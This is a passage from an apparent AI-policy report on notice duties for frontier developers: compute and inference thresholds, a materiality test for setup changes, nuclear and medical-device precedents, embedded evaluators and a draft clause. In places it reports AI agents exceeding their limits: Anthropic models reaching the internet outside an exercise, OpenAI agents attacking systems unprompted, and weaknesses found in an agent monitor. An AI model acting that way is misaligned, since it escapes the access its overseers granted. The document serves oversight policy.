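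| Rate limits | In use | How much work one customer can run at once |
| Sealed hardware that certifies what ran on it | Two to three years | Which model a company really used |
| Cryptographic proof of each answer | Five to ten years | The same, without revealing the weights |
| Power monitoring for each request | Speculative | An independent check on the amount of computing |

"In use" means that the technology exists commercially, not that its records would satisfy a regulator. The ratings also assume a cooperative deployer, and *Beyond Training* finds no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Under a notice duty, the deployer is usually the company that has to report, so the reliability of the records depends on that company's honesty.

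Usage against a threshold for single runs would be easy to measure because providers already bill by the token. If the threshold were 10^22 operations, the model from the worked example, which needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, would have to use 25 billion tokens on one task to cross it. The rule would need to define a task carefully, since a popular service handling a trillion tokens a day would reach the same total every 36 minutes by answering ordinary questions.

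Such a rule would also have missed Anthropic's incidents. If a model of this size wrote 50 tokens a second for 34 hours, it would produce about six million tokens and use about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly one four-thousandth of the threshold. Even if reading the results of its actions took a hundred times as much computing, the run would stay well below the threshold. A run threshold might catch a large search for weaknesses in encryption, but a model with new access can do harm with very little computing.

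Counting inference alongside training requires a conversion rate between the two, because adding up every answer a model gives would measure how much it is used. Ruiloba Portilla, who studied the question during a MIRI fellowship but wrote independently of the institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more inference to match the larger one. The token counts given for one science benchmark, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply about 14 times more.

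At the higher rate, a model trained with C operations and given r times a reference reasoning budget would count as

C × r^(1 ÷ 1.4).

The worked example, trained with 4.4 × 10^25 operations, would reach 10^26 at about 3.2 times the reference budget. The imaginary model, trained with 9.1 × 10^25, would need only 14% more than the reference budget, so a trivial change of settings could trigger the duty. The result also depends heavily on who chooses the reference.

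A single rate also suits some tasks much better than others. Ruiloba Portilla compared two sizes of the open model gpt-oss. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same increase in reasoning, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools. Extra inference can also replace only so much training. *Beyond Training* suggests that heavy inference might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, that would take about 630 times more inference, and longer answers eventually stop helping. But the analysis behind that rate didn't cover repeated attempts at the same problem, so the limit may be looser for problems whose answers a computer can check.

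Ruiloba Portilla advises leaving room in training thresholds for gains from inference. Duties on the deployed system are a better fit for notice about changed use, though, because permission records show new access and token records show a larger budget, without any need to convert inference gains into training compute.

### A thousand changes a day

Regulating the deployed system is difficult because it changes so often. A developer might have 200 internal agents, each modified once a week, and 20,000 business customers who each change their own setup once a month. Together, these would amount to about 250,000 changes a year. If each required a notice, the authority would receive a thousand every working day from one company.

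A law can't exempt changes just because they look minor. Very few sentences in a prompt matter a great deal, but some do. For example, Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet during an exercise if the prompt had explained clearly which systems were part of it.

Changes made by customers need different treatment because the developer can't see most of them, though it does decide what its platform permits. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic lets customers in its first usage tier make 50 requests a minute and those in its fourth make 4,000. Governments could reasonably require a developer to give notice before it sharply raises such limits for everyone or offers customers a new kind of tool. The developer shouldn't have to report each customer's scaffolding. If it publishes the weights, no platform limits apply, so the notice before release should describe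 what the model can do with the best tools and the most inference compute that the developer can test.

The tests in existing law help very little with changes that a developer makes itself. The EU's one-third rule measures only added training, and California law does not define "substantially modified". The same problem has existed for longer in nuclear power and medical devices.

### How nuclear plants screen their changes

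An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and evaluates possible accidents. The federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets the operator change what the report describes without permission, unless the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria.

Four criteria apply if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of accidents, or the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions, that the report has already evaluated. Two apply if the change would create the possibility of a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The last two apply if the change would alter a design limit on the barriers that contain radioactive material, or would depart from the report's methods of evaluation. The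 operator must keep a written justification for each evaluated change it makes without permission, and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every two years.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes the stages of this process. Staff first check whether the rule applies, then screen the change for any adverse effect on what the equipment is designed to do. Only changes that fail the screening get a full evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC's staff estimated that each reactor had about 475 screenings a year, leading to about five evaluations. A site applied for a licence amendment on these criteria alone about once in ten years.

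At the same rate, the hypothetical developer's 10,400 internal changes a year would lead to about 110 full evaluations. The duty to give notice should start around the point where a change leads to a full evaluation, because a threshold high enough to justify requiring permission would produce almost no notices. An office with technical staff could handle the resulting two notices a week.

The nuclear experience also contains warnings. The inspector general found that the guidance didn't clearly define "more than minimal", and that one inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to work out what the phrase meant. The NRC also decided that from October 2016 it would stop reviewing the two-yearly summaries and rely on inspections.

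The operator of the San Onofre plant in California used the rule to replace steam generators from 2009 without prior approval. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that one leaked in 2012 and that the NRC blamed premature wear on vibration caused by design changes. The plant closed permanently in 2013. Utility Dive reports that a former NRC official told investigators a licence review might have found the flaw. That is uncertain, but the operator was judging its own change and had an incentive to conclude that it didn't need permission.

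Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. One such measure, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, is the expected frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core. AI has no equivalent, since a time horizon measures ability and nobody can convert it into the yearly probability of a disaster.

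Three parts of the rule would work well for AI. Developers could compare each change with a written baseline, in this case the last notice. The criterion about accidents "of a different type" doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. The rule also treats a change of evaluation method as a change in itself, which would stop a developer from switching to easier tests between notices.

### Approving medical software changes in advance

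The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan list the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

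A company that makes software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new scanners, and to release an update only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Updates that pass can go straight to hospitals. The company must apply again if it wants the software to find tumours as well, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

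An AI developer could file a similar plan with its first notice. The plan might allow the developer to raise the reasoning budget to as much as five times its current level and to add any tool that only reads company documents. It might also name the test that staff will run after each change and the score at which the permission ends. The authority would know in advance what changes to expect, and the developer could make hundreds of them without another notice.

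The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use to limit the plan's scope, so limits on access would have to do so instead. The FDA also reviews a medical plan before it takes effect, whereas an office that only receives notices couldn't reject a plan to "improve agent performance". The law would therefore have to specify the plan's minimum contents, including numerical limits.

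Plans also can't be the only way to reduce the number of notices, because a rule for AI has to work for developers that never file a plan. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found most makers of AI devices weren't using such plans.

### A draft materiality test

Combining the two systems gives a test that a developer can apply to each change. The developer would have to give notice two weeks before changing a reported model's setup if, compared with the setup in its last notice, the change would do any of the following:

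1. Give the model a new class of access from a fixed list: the open internet, credentials that can change company or outside systems, money, physical equipment, or the power to start training runs or further copies of itself.
2. Remove or weaken a safeguard or barrier that the last notice described.
3. Double the model's time horizon, or enable it to complete a listed dangerous task for the first time, on the same tests as before.
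4. Multiply the computing power available for one task by ten or more, counting all copies together, unless tests have already shown that the change doesn't meet the third condition.

The first condition adapts the nuclear criterion about new types of accident. The second matters because weights that are safe to use with safeguards can be dangerous without them. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, but the models in the tests ran without them. The fourth is a fallback for developers that don't test. By Ruiloba Portilla's conversion rates, ten times more inference compute is equivalent to roughly five to seven times more training compute.

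As with a relative compute trigger, measuring from the last notice stops developers from avoiding notice by splitting a large change into smaller ones. A change plan could raise the limit in the fourth condition, but it could never authorise a new class of access in advance. For every change made without notice, the developer would keep a short written explanation of why it gave none.

In a routine change, a team might rewrite the prompt of an internal coding agent that can already read the company's files, add a tool for searching the company's manuals and raise the agent's reasoning budget by 30%. In a quick test, the agent's time horizon is 30 hours, up from 27. None of the four conditions applies, so an engineer records the reason in a line or two and the team resumes using the agent.

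Another team wants to use the same checkpoint to buy supplies. It plans to give the model open internet access, an email account, a payment card and memory that lasts for months, and to have up to 50 copies work together. The internet access and the payment card each meet the first condition, and the 50 copies meet the fourth unless the team has already tested the new setup. Notice is due even if the model's test scores haven't changed. Officials could then ask what the spending limit is, who watches the agents and how quickly someone can switch them off.

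### Strong on access, weak on gradual gains

This trigger gives early warning of planned access, because an administrator has to grant the permission before the model can use it. When access is accidental, notice comes afterward, if at all. The trigger also gives less warning of gains from better scaffolding. Engineers usually have to build the new software before they can test it, so the warning covers only the time between the test and wider use.

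Developers can identify new permissions and larger budgets from their own records, but deciding whether a change weakens a safeguard takes judgement. The nuclear inspectors' trouble with the word "minimal" suggests that the authority should publish many worked examples to guide these decisions.

Outsiders would find it hard to check that a developer had reported everything. To look for other cases of accidental internet access, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. A government office could not repeat that work for several companies, but it could inspect a sample of the permission logs and written reasons. It should plan to do so from the start instead of relying on summaries that may go unread.

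The test would catch changes that a compute count misses, but it isn't designed to detect gains from further training, so it can only supplement another trigger. It should produce few needless notices if the list of access classes is short. If the list grew to include every new tool, there would again be too many notices.

A developer could try to avoid later notices by listing every class of access in its first notice, arguing that the model might need them all someday. The baseline should therefore include only access that the model already has or will receive by a stated date. As with first use, the clause should also treat a contractor's setup as the developer's own.

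## Using regular reports and standing access instead of an event

A compute threshold, a test score, a first day of use and a new permission each tie notice to one event in a series of small changes. Large pretraining runs used to be natural points for notice because regulators could see them coming, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. There is no such point when a developer improves its models every week and the software around them every day.

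A legislature could therefore name the companies that matter and require them to report on a fixed schedule or give outsiders permanent access, instead of looking for the right event to trigger notice.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for this approach. Its sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper offers the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on computing power.

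Much of the case for a spending threshold rests on problems with the alternatives. A compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It is also unclear whether a model trained below the threshold should count if its developer used a much more efficient design discovered by a larger model. Triggers based on dangerous abilities have a worse problem, because a developer that would take on new duties after finding such an ability has a reason not to look for it. Under a spending threshold, the developer has the same duties whatever its tests show.

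Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates medicines product by product because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial companies as a whole because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Some AI risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a research secret, or might run hundreds of small models together to do what none of them could do alone.

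The number of reports would also be manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so quarterly reporting would produce 20 to 40 reports a year.

### Companies that a spending threshold misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan count it as an advantage that a high threshold spares small companies, but it would also spare a small company with a strong model. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler used, the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek's R1 would cost about $2.8 million. The research leading up to such a model costs far more, but it could still be much less than $1 billion.

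The law could add a second condition that covers any company once one of its models, in the authority's own tests, reaches at least half the longest time horizon that a covered company has reported. The authority can test released models without the developer's help. This condition would apply too late for the company's first strong model, but the company would have to report its plans for the next one.

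Open weights cause a different problem, because anyone who downloads a strong model can build on training that somebody else paid for. The reinforcement learning stage in the worked example, 8 × 10^24 operations, would cost about $5.6 million at the same price. The original developer can't report what strangers do with its weights, however often it files. It can list planned weight releases in its reports, which would give officials some months to prepare. After a release, the authority would have to find and test the important modified versions itself.

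A company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could also avoid the threshold by dividing the work among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Adding up the spending of all companies under common control would prevent this. Partnerships are harder to cover, since one firm may own the chips, another train the model and a third use it. The law could count everything the partners spend on a joint model towards each partner's total, and transfer the reporting duty to whoever acquires the weights.

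Companies also have some room to evade the requirement through accounting. The sample statute defines covered research partly by its aim, so a company might describe reinforcement learning as product support. A threshold that counted all computing spending except the cost of serving customers would be harder to dispute.

### Quarterly reports of plans and forecasts

A spending threshold determines which companies must report, but not when they must report or what they must cover. California's quarterly summaries cover risk assessments a company has already made. A forward-looking report would cover, say, the next six months. For each planned round of training, including reinforcement learning, it would give the dates, the expected number of computing operations and the capability the company expects the model to have at the end, with a range. It would also list planned internal uses.

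Regular reports could tell officials about a training run before it starts. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. The start moved from November to January, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The public learned of the delay on 30 November from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A forward-looking report filed on 1 October would presumably have listed the November run, and officials could have asked then whether the security was ready.

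The authority needs staff who can compare each forecast with what happened, and the power to demand missing figures. Companies' existing reports suggest that officials would use that power often. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

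The public version of a report can also be more confident than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but its private central estimate was only just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. That difference supports Khan's recommendation that companies file unredacted reports with a regulator.

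The larger weakness is delay. If a company closes its figures two weeks before filing a quarterly report, they are two weeks old on arrival and fifteen weeks old just before the next report. On the current trend, time horizons grow by about 94% in fifteen weeks. Monthly reports would reduce the most growth the government could miss to about 32%, but five to ten companies would then file 60 to 120 reports a year.

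Checking a report takes even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date.

### Evaluators inside the company

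Evaluators who work inside a company don't have to wait for a report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access an employee has. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cites the example of supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

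Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for a law. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

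Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow decisions about how the models are used and talk directly to staff. Such evaluators would be able to see a capability jump from reinforcement learning or a new tool within days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but its point about timing is sound. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to another example, a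 three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's agents.

But the government doesn't automatically learn what an evaluator knows. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked on their study of Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October and published it a week later. If they had noticed a dangerous jump in the first week, officials relying on the published study wouldn't have learned of it until November. Amodei's plan has evaluators report incidents, which wouldn't include a checkpoint that is much stronger than expected but has harmed nobody. A law would have to specify which findings evaluators must report, to which office and within how many days.

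Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. Midway through the same study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An earlier METR exercise examined four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than particular models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that, until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without public mention. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected such decisions.

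Funding complicates this further. Anthropic pays Accenture, whereas METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study but accepted free use of the company's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, which together averages at least $400 million a year. That is nearly five times the minimum annual budget that IFP recommended for CAISI, the office that might have to read the results.

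A legislature could charge every covered company a fee and let the authority choose and pay the evaluators. It should also make access compulsory and let evaluators report confidentially to the authority, without redaction by the company. Evaluators would still have to sample the changes. At the hypothetical developer with 200 internal agents that each change once a week, six evaluators would each have about 33 changes to review per week, in addition to new checkpoints.

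### Speed limits and their critics

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and the new model may still do safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the period could grow over time.

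A waiting period would work well with a notice requirement. If the developer had to inform the government on the first day of a 60-day wait, officials would have two months before the model began work on its successor. But Anthropic's waiting period starts after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", and the company decides when training has ended and which models qualify. Reinforcement learning can continue for months, so the law would also have to cover checkpoints that staff use for their work before training officially ends.

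Outsiders find the voluntary version far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from extreme levels of capability, so six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days to the whole sequence. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. Anthropic's position doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the company that benefits most from the current order design the rules alone.

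The AI Futures Project's proposals from August are much stricter. Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, about twenty times Anthropic's wait. Alternatively, they suggest companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Their preferred long-term system would cap the risk a company may impose, as judged by outside assessors. They concede that such judgments are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. They say the proposals came from about a week of brainstorming.

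These are limits, but a notice duty could use the same measurements without the caps. If the share of a company's computing power used for capability research rose from 5% to 15%, officials would want to know within days. Auditors would need access to the company's records to see the change, and Anthropic decided not to let METR check how it divides its computing power.

### Notice when progress speeds up

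A law could also require notice when a company's progress exceeds a stated rate, which would be a weaker measure than the growth limits in the SAFE AI draft. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so tracking compute would not have revealed it.

The difficulty is that a rate takes time to measure. Suppose that a company's index score normally rises by 16.6 points a year and that each score has a standard error of two points. The error in a yearly rate calculated from two scores taken t years apart is

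2 × √2 ÷ t.

After three months, the error is about 11 points a year. If the company has doubled its pace, the true rate is 16.6 points above normal, which is only one and a half times the error, so chance could easily explain the result. After six months, the error falls to about 5.7 points, and a doubling is easy to distinguish from chance. More frequent tests would help somewhat, but not if they all share the same flaw.

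The choice of method can affect the result as much as random error. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A legal threshold of 1.5 would have required notice under some of these methods but not others. The law should therefore fix the index, the method and the baseline in advance. The baseline must also stay the same from year to year, because if the rule compared each year only with the last, a company that doubled its pace and kept it there would look normal after a year.

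The authority would learn from such a notice that development had sped up, but not which dangerous ability was likely to appear. It could respond by asking for the cause, requiring more frequent reports and lowering its warning levels. For example, if tests run every 30 days, the authority wants 30 days' warning, and the level of concern is a time horizon of 100 hours, the warning level is 68 hours when time horizons double every 3.6 months. It has to fall to 46 hours if time horizons start to double every 1.8 months.

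### Urgent news between reports

Suppose a company files a report on 1 January 2027 and forecasts that its best model will have a time horizon of 40 to 60 hours by the end of March. On 10 February, a round of reinforcement learning produces a checkpoint with a time horizon of 90 hours. The next report is due on 1 April, 50 days later. The company may use the checkpoint for weeks before then, while the government's latest information is a forecast that the company knows is wrong.

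The simplest remedy is to require the company to correct its last report to the authority within three days whenever a result falls outside the forecast range or the company moves a planned use to an earlier date. In this example, the correction would be due by 13 February. This is an event trigger, but the company's own forecast sets the threshold, so the legislature doesn't have to guess which score will matter in two years. A company could still avoid corrections by forecasting a range of 10 to 500 hours. The authority should be able to reject ranges that wide, and a fixed warning level should apply regardless of the forecast. Amodei's framework also combines standing access with event triggers, since Parekh reports that it would require a risk assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use.

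Standing duties do better on the test about needless notices than on the other five, because the number of reports depends on how many companies must report and how often. Companies can also easily tell whether the law covers them, since they know what they spend, and outsiders can check much of that spending in audited accounts. Checking a report's contents is much harder without evaluators inside the company.

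In principle, these duties cover capability gains from any source, including many small ones that would never trigger a notice on their own. A forward-looking report can give months of warning about planned training, embedded evaluators can give days, and a pace-of-progress rule usually confirms what has already happened. None gives reliable warning of an unexpected gain unless someone must also report it immediately. If the law counts whole corporate groups, companies would find it easier to submit reports on time with little information in them than to reorganise to escape coverage.

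## Writing the clause and testing it on the same cases

Suppose the imaginary model whose training totals 9.1 × 10^25 operations starts reinforcement learning on day 0 with a time horizon of 40 hours. On day 45 a checkpoint reaches 100 hours, the level that worries the government. Staff begin using it for real work on day 50, and the company releases it on day 140. The company tests a checkpoint every 15 days, and the horizon grows at a steady percentage rate, so the tests show 54 hours on day 15 and 74 on day 30.

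| Trigger | When notice is due | Compared with first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute above 10^26 | Never | No notice |
| Later training that adds 20% to the total | Never, since it adds 14% | No notice |
| A test passes a warning level of 68 hours | Day 30 | 20 days before |
| 14 days before internal use | Day 36 | 14 days before |
| A test passes 100 hours | Day 45 | 5 days before |
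| Correction of a quarterly forecast of 60 to 80 hours, within three days | Day 48 | 2 days before |
| 30 days before release | Day 110 | 60 days after |
| Publication at release | Day 140 | 90 days after |

The company must give notice 14 days before internal use, on day 36, but the decisive test isn't until day 45. On day 36 the company knows that it wants a new model for its staff by day 50, but its latest test result is the 74 hours from day 30. If the duty covers only models that have already reached 100 hours, the company can't comply, because no such model exists on day 36 and the deadline has passed by day 45.

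A drafter can solve this by making the company wait until day 59, accepting shorter notice, or basing the duty on what the company expects. A duty based on expectations works best as the main rule because it doesn't delay anyone, with shorter notice as the fallback for unexpected results.

The five days that a test result gives could also be lost if the company had two weeks to send the notice, as in the EU, because it could then wait until day 59. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends the same 14 days for updating a risk report after a change invalidates the company's safety argument. That is reasonable for a long technical document, but a notice meant to arrive before the model's first use has to be short enough to send within a day.

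### Five cases

The calendar describes one kind of gain, so the triggers also need testing on other kinds. A government would want to know about the change in each of these invented cases.

1. A company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to an old base model that took 4 × 10^25. The time horizon rises from 30 hours to 110.
2. A company trains a new base model with better methods. It takes 2 × 10^25 operations and also reaches 110 hours.
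3. Engineers give a model already in use open internet access and a payment card. Its weights and test scores stay the same.
4. A company uses a new model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for its own research for a year and never releases it.
5. A second, smaller firm distils another company's model with 2.6 × 10^24 operations and reaches 110 hours. Alternatively, it fine-tunes published weights that took 4 × 10^25 operations, adding only 10^24.

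In the first, second and fifth cases, release comes three months after staff start using the model. Every trigger applies to every company, except the quarterly report, which covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. "Late" means after use of the model or the new tools has begun.

| Trigger | 1. More RL | 2. New base | 3. New tools | 4. Internal only | 5. Second firm | Reason for misses and late notices | A needless notice |
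|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^26 | No | No | No | No | No | All the totals are lower, and tools take no training | A wasteful run produces a mediocre model |
| 20% added to the last total | Yes | No | No | No | No | New models have no earlier total; tools add no training; fine-tuning adds 2.5% | Long training only adds new languages |
| Test or forecast at a set level | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The tools leave the scores unchanged | The company abandons the checkpoint after testing it |
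| 14 days before use of a stronger checkpoint | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The model was already in use | A small firm's best model goes from two hours to four |
| Material change of setup | No | No | Yes | No | No | New weights are not a change of setup | A weak model gets a web browser |
| Quarterly report of plans | Yes | Yes | Late | Yes | No | Tools can arrive between reports; the second firm spends too little | Nothing has changed since the last report |
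| 30 days before release | Late | Late | No | No | Late | Staff use comes first, and two cases involve no release | A product gets a minor update |

The 10^26-operation threshold does badly partly because all five cases fall below it. For a planned pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 operations, it would trigger notice before training started, when there would be no model to test. That is a good reason to keep it alongside other triggers.

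The test and internal-use triggers both miss new tools, which the setup trigger catches. They also both depend on the company's own tests, because only a test can show that a checkpoint is stronger than the last one. Combining them protects much better against a late test than against a misleading one.

The second firm is also difficult because the table assumes that it knows about the duty and tests its model, and a firm with forty employees may do neither. Requiring every company that fine-tunes a model to file a notice would produce thousands of useless filings. It would be better to limit the duty to models near a warning level and have the authority publish an inexpensive screening test, so that a small firm can find out in an afternoon whether the duty applies.

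### How merger notices handle timing and gaps

For almost fifty years, American law has required companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains that before the 1976 law, companies often completed mergers before the agencies had looked at them, and courts were reluctant to break them up afterwards. Late action is also difficult with AI models, because a company that has rebuilt its research around a model won't readily give it up, and nobody can recall stolen weights.

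The companies don't need a final contract to file. Under eCFR's *Part 803—Transmittal Rules*, the federal regulations on these filings, a letter of intent is enough if the filer swears that it intends in good faith to complete the deal and supplies a document with enough detail about it. But a bidder's notice is deficient if the announced offer is for "up to 55 percent" of a company's shares, because the bidder might buy almost none. A developer's forecast of a time horizon of "up to 500 hours" would be just as uninformative.

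If the agencies need more information, they can send a "second request" before the 30 days end, which gives them another 30 days after the companies answer. They can also end the wait early if they have no concerns.

The waiting period starts when the agencies receive a complete notice, or an incomplete one with a statement of reasons. For each gap, that statement must explain why the filer can't answer, what a full answer would have needed, who has the information and what the filer did to find it. If a filing breaks the rules, the waiting period starts only when a proper one arrives. In practice, according to the National Law Review, staff settle small defects by telephone or email while the waiting period continues, but filings with serious defects "bounce" and the filers have to start again.

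This arrangement works because a poor filing delays the deal. A pure notice duty has no waiting period to restart, so a developer could send one vague paragraph and lose nothing. The law can fix this by treating an incomplete notice as no notice unless it explains why it is incomplete, so penalties build up until a proper one arrives.

The length of the form has caused more trouble. The agencies introduced a much longer one in February 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. According to *Antitrust MonTHly February 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Thompson Hine, the court found that only about 8% of filings lead to an investigation, that the FTC couldn't name one illegal merger the longer form would have prevented, and that it had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. The FTC has appealed. The merger statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce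 and Trade*, lets the agencies require information that is "necessary and appropriate", which leaves room to dispute how much they can ask for. An AI law would be safer from this kind of challenge if the legislature wrote a short list of contents itself and let officials ask follow-up questions.

The comparison is limited because a merger usually happens once and has a dated contract, whereas a model changes every week. The merger agencies can also sue under antitrust law if they object to a merger they are notified of. An AI office may have no comparable law to enforce, so the value of its notices depends more on preparation.

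### A model clause

The draft below combines the triggers. "The Office" is the authority that receives notices. A schedule to the law would list the first warning levels.

1. A covered developer must notify the Office at the earliest of these times:
   - (a) when it commits computing power to training that it expects to take a model's total above 10^26 operations, or 20% above the total in its last notice, and in any case before that training starts;
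   - (b) one day after it first expects a model to reach a warning level within 60 days, or a test shows that one has;
   - (c) 14 days before a checkpoint first does real work inside the company, if the developer expects the checkpoint to be at a warning level by then or does not plan to test it first;
   - (d) 14 days before a material change to a reported model's access, tools, safeguards or computing budget;
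   - (e) 30 days before it releases a model at a warning level.
2. A developer expects an event if the chance is at least one in five on the evidence it has, or would have if it had run the tests that the Office requires.
3. If an unexpected test result leaves too little time for full notice, the developer must notify the Office within one day and wait three days before the use, change or release.
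4. The notice must describe the model's origins, test results, forecasts, planned uses and dates, access, safeguards and security, and name a contact who can answer at any hour. It must give reasons for any gap. A company officer must certify it.
5. One notice covers all checkpoints trained from the same weights for one year, or until one reaches the next warning level. Later events in paragraph 1 require an update at the times set there. The developer must also correct the notice within three days if a planned date moves forward or a result falls outside the forecast.
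6. The Office must keep notices confidential, except from courts, Congress and agencies that need them to prepare.
7. No notice is due for tests on isolated computers or for customers' own changes. For a named, time-limited safety project, notice is due on the day it starts.
8. A covered developer is a corporate group that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, or has a model at a warning level in its own tests or the Office's. The levels in the schedule apply until the Office replaces them.

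With a warning level of 68 hours, the first notice could come as early as day 1 if the developer began the training stage believing there was at least a one-in-five chance of reaching 68 hours within 60 days. If it honestly put the chance at one in ten, the test on day 30 would require notice by day 31, which is 19 days before internal use. If the model stayed at 60 hours until day 30 and then jumped to 100 on day 45, notice would be due on day 46. The three-day wait would end on day 49, so staff could still start using the model on day 50.

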